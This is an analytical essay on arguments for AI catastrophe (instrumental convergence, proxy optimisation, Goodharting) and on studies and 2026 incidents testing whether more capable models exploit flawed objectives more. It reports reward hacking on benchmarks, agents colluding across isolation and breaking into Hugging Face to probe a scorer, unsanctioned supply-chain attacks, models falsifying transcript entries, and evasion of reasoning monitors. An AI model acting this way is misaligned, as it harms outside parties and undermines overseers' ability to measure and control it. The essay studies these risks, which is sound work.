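None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions a degree of intelligence. He uses the word "intelligence" in his introduction, but a footnote explains that he means abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, not "optimization power". Readers who dislike the word can substitute those abilities. He also avoids modelling agents as utility maximisers, so doubts about the coherence theorems do little to weaken his argument. He calls the familiar comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

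The computer scientist Stuart Russell adopts the optimisation definition. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. But he is describing what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply an objective and a machine optimises it. The book argues against building machines this way, and Russell would prefer machines that remain uncertain about what people want. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, quotes a remark in which Russell explains the problem with the standard model without mentioning intelligence. He says that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them.

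Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a narrower argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. During training, the state of the world always matches the number in front of the camera, so the agent cannot tell which of them determines its reward. It can easily find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward follows the number on the paper, an agent that plans to maximise reward has an incentive to take permanent control of the camera and keep away anybody who might interfere.

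Hutter helped to devise universal intelligence, and by that measure an agent that takes over its camera does better than one that leaves it alone, because the formula counts only the reward received. Still, the 2022 argument relies on the specific assumptions that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people, plans sensibly under uncertainty and can beat those who try to stop it. The main doubt is whether training produces agents that plan for reward at all. Alexander Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, as a treat does with a dog, and that a trained system need not aim for reward.

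In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers similarly reformulated the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by recursive self-improvement. Critics had objected that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to climb. Chalmers replaced the single scale with two capacities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with still more. The second, H, is a capacity we care about that rises along with G. For example, G might be skill at designing AI systems, and H skill at persuasion.

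The word "proportionately" matters a great deal. If each system designs a successor that is 10 percent better at design, the 25th successor is nearly 11 times as good as the original. If the first gain is 10 percent but each later gain is half the one before, no successor is ever 1.25 times as good as the original.

| Argument | The argument without "intelligence" | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
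| Bostrom | A system that plans, predicts and persuades better than anyone could have almost any final goal. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so a system with a bad goal would have reason to take what people need. | Someone builds such a system. Its goal is bad. It goes far enough to endanger everyone, and nobody can stop it. |
| Carlsmith | Some systems that plan, understand power and excel at the tasks that bring it will have faulty objectives, and will take control from people. | All six premises, including that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but faulty ones. |
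| Russell | A machine that pursues a fixed, incomplete objective sacrifices what the objective leaves out, and does so more thoroughly as it improves. | Developers build machines that treat objectives as fixed. The things left out compete with the things included. Corrections come too late. |
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | A system that plans to maximise reward will learn to control the signal that delivers it, and will defend that control. | Training produces systems that plan for reward. They can test the signal cheaply and overpower people who object. |
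| Chalmers | Systems that are better than people at designing systems will design better ones still, and other capacities will rise too. | The gains do not shrink at each step. The capacities that matter keep rising with design skill. Nothing interrupts the process. |

The entries in the right-hand column make no claim about the nature of intelligence, so showing that the optimisation definition is right or wrong would not settle whether any of them is true. Chalmers's argument also has no premise about goals, so on its own it is compatible with an explosion of capability in systems that do exactly what people ask.

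### From possible goals to likely ones

Bostrom's argument has a gap that rewording cannot fix. The orthogonality thesis says only that a highly capable system could have a bad goal, but the argument requires that one is reasonably likely to. The thesis's name makes this easy to miss, because "orthogonal" suggests that capability and goals are uncorrelated, which is a much stronger claim than the one Bostrom defended.

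Some people argue that a machine's goal will almost certainly be incompatible with human survival, because compatible goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. But this treats training as a random draw. Nearly all of the roughly 2 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters are gibberish, yet people mostly write sense because they are trying to. Developers are also trying to produce particular results. They do not want their product to kill them, and they may prefer to build limited services or find that decent behaviour is no harder to train than any other kind.

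A better reason to worry is that training rewards what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training, as in Yudkowsky's example of the molecular smiley faces. How often training produces the wrong goal depends on the training method and on how well developers can check what a system has learned. We can't estimate this frequency from orthogonality or from any definition of intelligence.

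Carlsmith treats the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise, the third of six. In 2021 he gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, for an overall probability of about 5 percent. He calls these estimates highly unstable, and by May 2022 his overall figure had risen above 10 percent. Redefining intelligence would not change any of the six estimates, though evidence about training could change any of them substantially.

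### How far would a system go for power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a second gap, in the argument for instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that things like resources would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with much of what he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

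The argument for existential risk requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it.

The informal defence starts from misalignment, and Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. But a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed this concern. Russell illustrates the danger with a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o,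 which was by then far from the best model available. Its response ruled out infecting anyone, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives.

The refusal is good evidence against one version of the worry, in which a machine takes an instruction literally because it understands nothing else. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, because Thorstad described the atrocity himself and asked for an opinion on it. A system working on a long task has to notice for itself that a useful step is also harmful. And most of the people he is answering worry about goals that come from training rather than from a prompt.

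Thorstad then discusses a 2021 theorem with which Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and later settle into one of three other permanent outcomes. Of the 24 ways to rank these four outcomes from best to worst, only 6 put shutdown first. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which plan far ahead would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

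One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With 97 of these states and the same three alternatives, 97 percent of the possible rankings put a Dreamland state first. If counting outcomes predicts behaviour, designers can make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as one dull outcome, then counting outcomes does not predict behaviour, and the original result about shutdown is also little evidence of what agents will do.

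Thorstad also doubts that an agent's values could easily have been ordered differently. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he might have preferred doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had tried to account for training by considering only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But they had to assume that training selects at random among those goals, which is close to what Thorstad disputes.

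His criticism of counting seems right, but it doesn't undermine the ordinary reasoning behind instrumental convergence. An agent with a task it cannot finish while switched off has a reason to stay on, whatever share of possible goals would give it such a reason. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. Thorstad looks for a tendency among a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some deployed systems will seek power. If companies run millions of agents, a rare fault is enough to produce some that seek power, and the question is then whether people and better-behaved machines can contain them.

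### A proxy that leaves something out

There is also a mathematical argument that involves neither intelligence nor a desire for power. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people value, and limits on how much of everything there can be. A machine changes the world step by step to increase a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as some of an uncounted attribute remains, the machine can give up a little of it to gain more of a counted one.

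Suppose we can divide up to 10 units between a and b. These might be hours of teaching, with a spent on exam material and b on everything else. The true value is √a + √b, but the proxy measures only a. At the start, a is 3 and b is 5, so 2 units are unused.

| a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

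The proxy rises at every step, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress. True value rises while the machine is using up the spare units, starts to fall once *a* can grow only by reducing *b*, and ends well below where it began.

In this model, a more capable machine is one that gets further down the table. It might be a brilliant planner or a blind search with plenty of time, because the proof does not depend on the method. True value doesn't drop below its starting level until *a* passes about 9.1, so a machine that could get no further than 9 would leave people slightly better off than before.

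The result depends on several assumptions:

- Resources are limited, so that beyond some point more a means less b.
- The machine can trade a against b freely. If pupils needed b in order to learn a, the proxy would protect b to some extent.
- Extra units are worth less the more one already has. With a true value of a + b instead, (10, 0) would be exactly as good as (5, 5).
- The machine continues until the proxy can go no higher.
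- Nobody stops it or changes the proxy on the way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The essential ones are that no attribute can increase forever without making the world impossible or undesirable, and that at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough. The case above does not meet these conditions because its true value can never be less than 0. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers were mostly positive but questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

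Neth thinks the theorem sets the wrong conditions. It excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although the table shows that proxies fail in such cases too. It also doesn't guarantee any harm if the uncounted attributes cannot fall very far. If the same machine starts from (1, 1), where the true value is 2, it still finishes at (10, 0), but the true value rises to 3.16.

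Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some uncounted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. The first starting point satisfies this condition, because no world with b at 0 is worth more than 3.16. The start at (1, 1) does not satisfy it. The danger therefore depends on how good things already are. A crude proxy may benefit people with little to lose, but people in a reasonably well-balanced world have more reason to fear one. Neth stresses that these results concern the long run, and that we can't tell from the model how soon the decline begins.

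Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the set-up can prevent the harm. If the machine must leave uncounted attributes as it found them, *b* stays at 5, *a* rises to 5 and the machine stops at the best possible point. If people can update the proxy, they can count *a* when it is scarce and switch to *b* when *b* runs short. Updating works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its proxy.

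Neth points out that choosing the right proxy at each stage requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much it matters, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. He suggests, more modestly, stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires only that people can roughly tell when this is happening and that the machine lets them switch it off. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) observe another weakness of regular feedback in *Extinction Risks from AI*: a system that people keep correcting can be understood as maximising their long-term approval, which is also a proxy.

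### When incompetence is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more recent formal argument about objectives that score only the results of what an agent does. Rewarding a system for curing cancer is an objective of this kind, but training it to imitate human actions is not, because that scores the actions themselves. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence depends on such objectives, since designers can reward a cure without knowing how to find one.

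Marklund and colleagues compare two uninformed robots. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot given a random objective does everything it can to bring about whatever scores highest, and the result may look nothing like the world we know. They define performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that lies between these two cases. They report that under their conditions nearly any fixed objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, and that limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this and produces something valuable. The table for a and b shows the same pattern.

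In their model, information about what people want would make an objective safe. A 10-bit message can pick out one objective from 1,024. They argue that picking out a safe one would take an impractically long message, whether designers write the objective in code or train it from people's choices.

"Capable enough" is a strong condition here, since the agent must know how its environment works and choose the best available policy for a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues also assume a situation where pursuing an arbitrary objective ends far worse than doing nothing. That is plausible if the machine can rearrange the world but false otherwise, so the model's assumptions include part of what sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

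### Pursuing a goal to the extreme

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would have to include before we could learn anything about extinction from it. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They name it after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The hypothesis does not specify how much optimisation this would take, or whether any machine could achieve it.

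The argument Kovarik and colleagues examine has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of physics. Second, a system with a faulty goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, humans need those surroundings to survive. Fourth, restrictions will fail against a powerful enough system. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade someone outside to act for it, upload a copy of itself over the wireless network, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never thought of.

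A model used to test this argument must be able to represent each step. It cannot simply label a basic quantity "human happiness", because the difficulty of defining happiness is part of what is in question. Nearly everything in the modelled world must be possible to modify or dismantle, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The model must also include at least one of the ways around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents. The case of a and b shows how a proxy can fail, but it is no use for judging the risk of extinction, because its two quantities are basic, nothing in it can be dismantled, and it contains no people.

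A model also has to be simple enough for experts to find the best strategy for a given goal and prove it is the best. The real world meets every requirement except this one, while the simple models that allow such proofs lack the features the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that rigorous theory may be out of reach. Experiments can't easily replace it, because the most informative ones might require building the systems whose safety is in doubt. Current scientific methods could therefore fail to detect the danger, if it exists.

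This is not evidence that the danger is real, nor does the lack of a proof count against it. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into parts that researchers can study separately. One part is how a system's exploitation of a faulty proxy changes as the system becomes more capable, which researchers can measure in systems too weak to threaten anyone.

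## Do more capable AI systems exploit misspecified goals more harmfully?

Researchers can test this claim without agreeing on what intelligence is. They can give the same flawed objective to several systems that differ in capability and check whether the more capable ones do more harm as they pursue it. Any reasonable measure of capability will do, such as a model's size, the length of its training or its scores on a set of tasks.

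Harm can grow because systems exploit the flaw more often, because more of their attempts succeed, or because each success does more damage:

expected harm per task = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × average damage from a success

Greater capability need not raise all three. A system that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat, and one that understands people well can more easily tell what they would object to. But when an abler system does cheat, it will probably succeed more often. The damage depends partly on its skill and partly on its access to money, computers and people. With invented figures, two systems might compare like this:

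| | Attempts per 1,000 tasks | Share that succeed | Damage per success | Expected harm per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 40 | 10% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Stronger system | 10 | 60% | $5,000 | $30,000 |

The stronger system cheats a quarter as often as the weaker one but does 7.5 times as much harm, so counting only attempts to cheat would make it look safer.

### Larger agents with flawed rewards

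In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained agents on these rewards, then scored them by the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

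The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

In one example, an agent controls a car that has to join motorway traffic. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 60 miles an hour, and all slow to 50 when an eleventh joins them, so the average speed falls to 50. If the eleventh car stops on the slip road instead, the average is 600 ÷ 11, or about 54.5, so the agent gets a higher reward even though its passenger never arrives. Larger networks learned to stop the car like this, while smaller ones learned to merge.

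The harm in the COVID-19 simulation is more debatable. The agent's reward covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was better policy by both standards in the reward, and it counted as worse only because the public might resent restrictions imposed before there were visible signs of infection.

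In the other four cases, larger networks did no harm. One version of Riverraid rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some agents found a bug that let them collect the reward without moving.

Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways too. Giving the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Longer training on another version of Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In most cases the proxy rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, so they were not obviously flawed.

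This experiment isolates capability unusually well, because within each comparison the flawed reward stays the same and only the agent changes. But Pan and colleagues chose the flaws, so five out of nine does not estimate how often real objectives go wrong. The true reward also combines frequency, success and damage into one number. The sudden shifts are probably the most important finding for safety testing, because someone who tested only the smaller traffic agents would have seen no sign of the problem.

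### Size of the optimiser and size of the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied a method for training AI assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

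Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (adjustable values). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimised answers to score well on a smaller model and scored those answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, much as true value does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal model.

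The simplest kind of optimisation is to have a language model write many answers and keep the one that the reward model rates highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α represents the initial benefit of optimising, and β represents how fast exploitation of the proxy eats into it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. It is back to zero when d is 4, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and then confirmed it in a test with up to 60,000.

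Making the reward model larger reduced β, so a more capable reward model was harder to exploit. The size of the language model had almost no effect on exploitation. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same value of d, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

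Model size had different effects here and in the traffic experiment, which may be why the results seem to conflict. A large traffic network could learn a strategy that a small one did not find. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger language model does not put more optimisation pressure on the reward model. If that is right, harm depends on how hard and how widely a system searches, and size is a good guide to this only in some settings.

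Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and they acknowledge that neither was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their trends may not hold for models that can. Their experiment also did not account for the difference between the answers people choose and the answers they really want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern when developers train a model on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Smaller models exploited the objective more crudely, relying more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. This line of work still has gaps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

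### Cheating that a model can recognise

Unlike a small traffic network, recent language models have an idea of what their designers wanted, but some of them still cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting how the tasks were set up or scored. When METR's researchers asked the models about it, the models showed that they knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating.

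Loosemore argues that a highly intelligent machine would not misread its instructions so badly. These models understood their instructions but cheated anyway. METR adds that their attempts were becoming more sophisticated and often succeeded. The damage was slight, usually a false score on a test.

A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The answer depended on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated:

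| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It also reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

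By the standard method, however, Sol was not the most capable model. Its score of 11.3 hours was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The comparison is partly circular, so it is only limited evidence that the models that cheat most are not always the most capable. The standard method counts cheating as failure, even on tasks the model could have done honestly, so cheating lowers a model's measured capability.

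METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had to review and approve the published account. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Falling rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026 and was much better at hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded at 63 percent of the easier tasks in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 14 percent for Sol.

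OpenAI's safety overview of Astra reports that, in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in one of OpenAI's simulations covering 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, flags for searching for passwords and similar credentials were more common with Astra.

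The frequency of serious misbehaviour in that simulation roughly halved while hacking ability rose sharply. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that more capable models always misbehave more often, but it does not settle whether expected harm fell. For illustration, if each flag marked an attempt at something as hard as Irregular's easier tasks, Sol would have succeeded about 10 times (14 percent of 73) and Astra about 21 times (63 percent of 34).

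A falling rate can also mean that testers are catching less misbehaviour. METR warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies than Sol, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests where OpenAI had instructed them to try. A count of flags is therefore less informative about Astra than it would be about a model that could not evade the monitors, although this is not evidence that Astra hid anything in the office simulation.

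### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards during the test.

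Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that some ExploitGym tasks were impossible as specified, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

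METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to pass that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

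The incident is the clearest real case so far of serious damage from pursuit of a proxy. Nobody had given the agents a goal that concerned Hugging Face, and METR's account does not suggest that they sought control of it for its own sake. They were trying to get a passing score, and outside access and help from other agents were useful for that. This is a small-scale example of the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts.

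It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that joined in were a small minority. The ones that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that even a more capable agent could not have completed honestly.

Capability mattered more for what the agents did next. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Because the agents cooperated, multiplying one agent's chance of success by the number of agents would have greatly underestimated the danger.

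The incident also does not show that larger models are worse. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI described an internal model in the experiments, presumably the same one, as highly persistent, and METR repeats that description. If persistence was the main difference between that model and Sol, training probably mattered more than size.

The investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the account says otherwise.

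### Astra and Sol in simulated attacks

OpenAI's figures imply that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite in a different setting. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in the middle of a difficult hacking test. Every earlier attempt had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They recorded whether the model went outside the test and attacked the developers of publicly available software, which might help it reach its assigned target.

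Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from fewer scenarios.

None of this affected a real system, because other language models simulated the internet, the software and the people. AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the activity the team saw.

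The percentages depend on both how often a model tries an attack and how often it can finish one. Some runs were still stuck at an early stage when the test ended, so a more capable model would complete more attacks than a weaker one even if both started them equally often. Astra is much better at hacking, which could explain part of the gap. It probably does not explain all of it, because Souly and colleagues also found that Astra took unsanctioned actions in general more often.

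Astra's behaviour depended heavily on its instructions. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. This suggests that much of the problem was how Astra interpreted an unclear limit, though the 4 attacks that occurred after the limit was clarified are harder to excuse.

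In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A well-behaved assistant should ask, but asking doesn't protect anyone if the assistant accepts an automatic message as an answer.

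Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation of their results to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nothing is real might attack more freely than it otherwise would. They suspect that this caused some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

AISI's findings and OpenAI's can both be right. Most office tasks have a legitimate solution, whereas AISI chose tasks where the obvious approaches had failed. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work but worse when it is stuck. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would then depend on how often users give it tasks it cannot complete by permitted means.

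### Successive Claude models

Anthropic's models do not show a steady trend either. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how the three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

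Three cases in 141,006 runs is about 2 in 100,000, but this rate is weak evidence of the models' tendencies, because they could reach the internet only through a configuration error and most runs presumably gave them no such opportunity. The improvement from the oldest model to the newest is encouraging, but it is based on only one incident for each.

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at AISI in late July. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI says two of the 19 involved Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

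AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of this case on 23 October 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the case from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. But the replays started from a history that Mythos 5 had produced and that had already led it to attack once. Other models might have attacked at other points, or might never have reached this one. A fairer comparison would also replay runs in which the other models misbehaved.

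AISI's experiments suggest how greater ability might make such behaviour worse. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI found more "motivated reasoning", biased towards conclusions that let the model continue with its plan, in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model did not attack less often. The model often accepted that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

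A model that reasons better can presumably produce better excuses as well as better plans. But the newer prototype stopped by itself, which suggests that this tendency does not have to grow with every new model.

### What changed besides capability

Comparisons between commercial models do not isolate the effect of capability, because developers change the training data, the rewards and the safety training at the same time as they make a model more capable. If Astra attacks more often than Sol in a simulation, the cause may be greater ability or a reward that favoured persistence. If Astra behaves better in an office, the reason may be safety training rather than greater understanding.

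AISI compared three OpenAI models, and Anthropic compared four models in its replays. That is too few models to separate these causes, because a single unusual training run can look like a trend. Sol's cheating, for example, might reflect something specific to Sol.

The test conditions also make the rates hard to apply elsewhere. AISI wrote its scenarios using guidance about what was likely to provoke the behaviour, which is a normal way to look for a rare fault. The 29.2 percent rate in those scenarios is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks people in normal use. The classifiers were also off, so the tests measured the model alone rather than the product that most customers use.

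A better experiment would borrow Pan and colleagues' design. A developer could save copies of one model at several points in its training, or train models of several sizes on the same data with the same rewards. It could then give all the models the same tasks, including some that are impossible to complete honestly, and separately record how often each one tried to cheat and how often it succeeded. Repeating the tests with the safeguards on would show how much of the harm they prevent. The models would have to be securely isolated, which the events of July showed is difficult.

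### Evidence about damage

Most of these results, including METR's cheating rates, OpenAI's flags and AISI's percentages, measure attempts or successes. Each of these three tests either could not harm outsiders or did not measure whether it had. Evidence about damage comes mainly from accidents, and there have not been many.

The accidents show at least that the damage can be real. Hugging Face suffered a breach, and Claude models broke into three organisations. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security. AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm from its own incident in July. The model involved, Mythos 5, was one of the most capable available, but a person on the other side refused to go along with it.

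The damage in these cases depended on the models' access as well as their ability. The accidents provide no comparison between models of different ability with the same access, so we cannot determine from them how much of the damage was due to ability.

Greater ability raises the limit on what a system could do with a given level of access, because a system cannot misuse a weakness it cannot find. Irregular's results suggest that this limit rose considerably between Sol and Astra. The number of tasks also matters. At the rate in OpenAI's simulation, 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, a million tasks would produce more than 600. If only a few of those did harm, the total damage would depend on how severe they were, and halving the rate from one model to the next would be little reassurance if the worst case became ten times as harmful.
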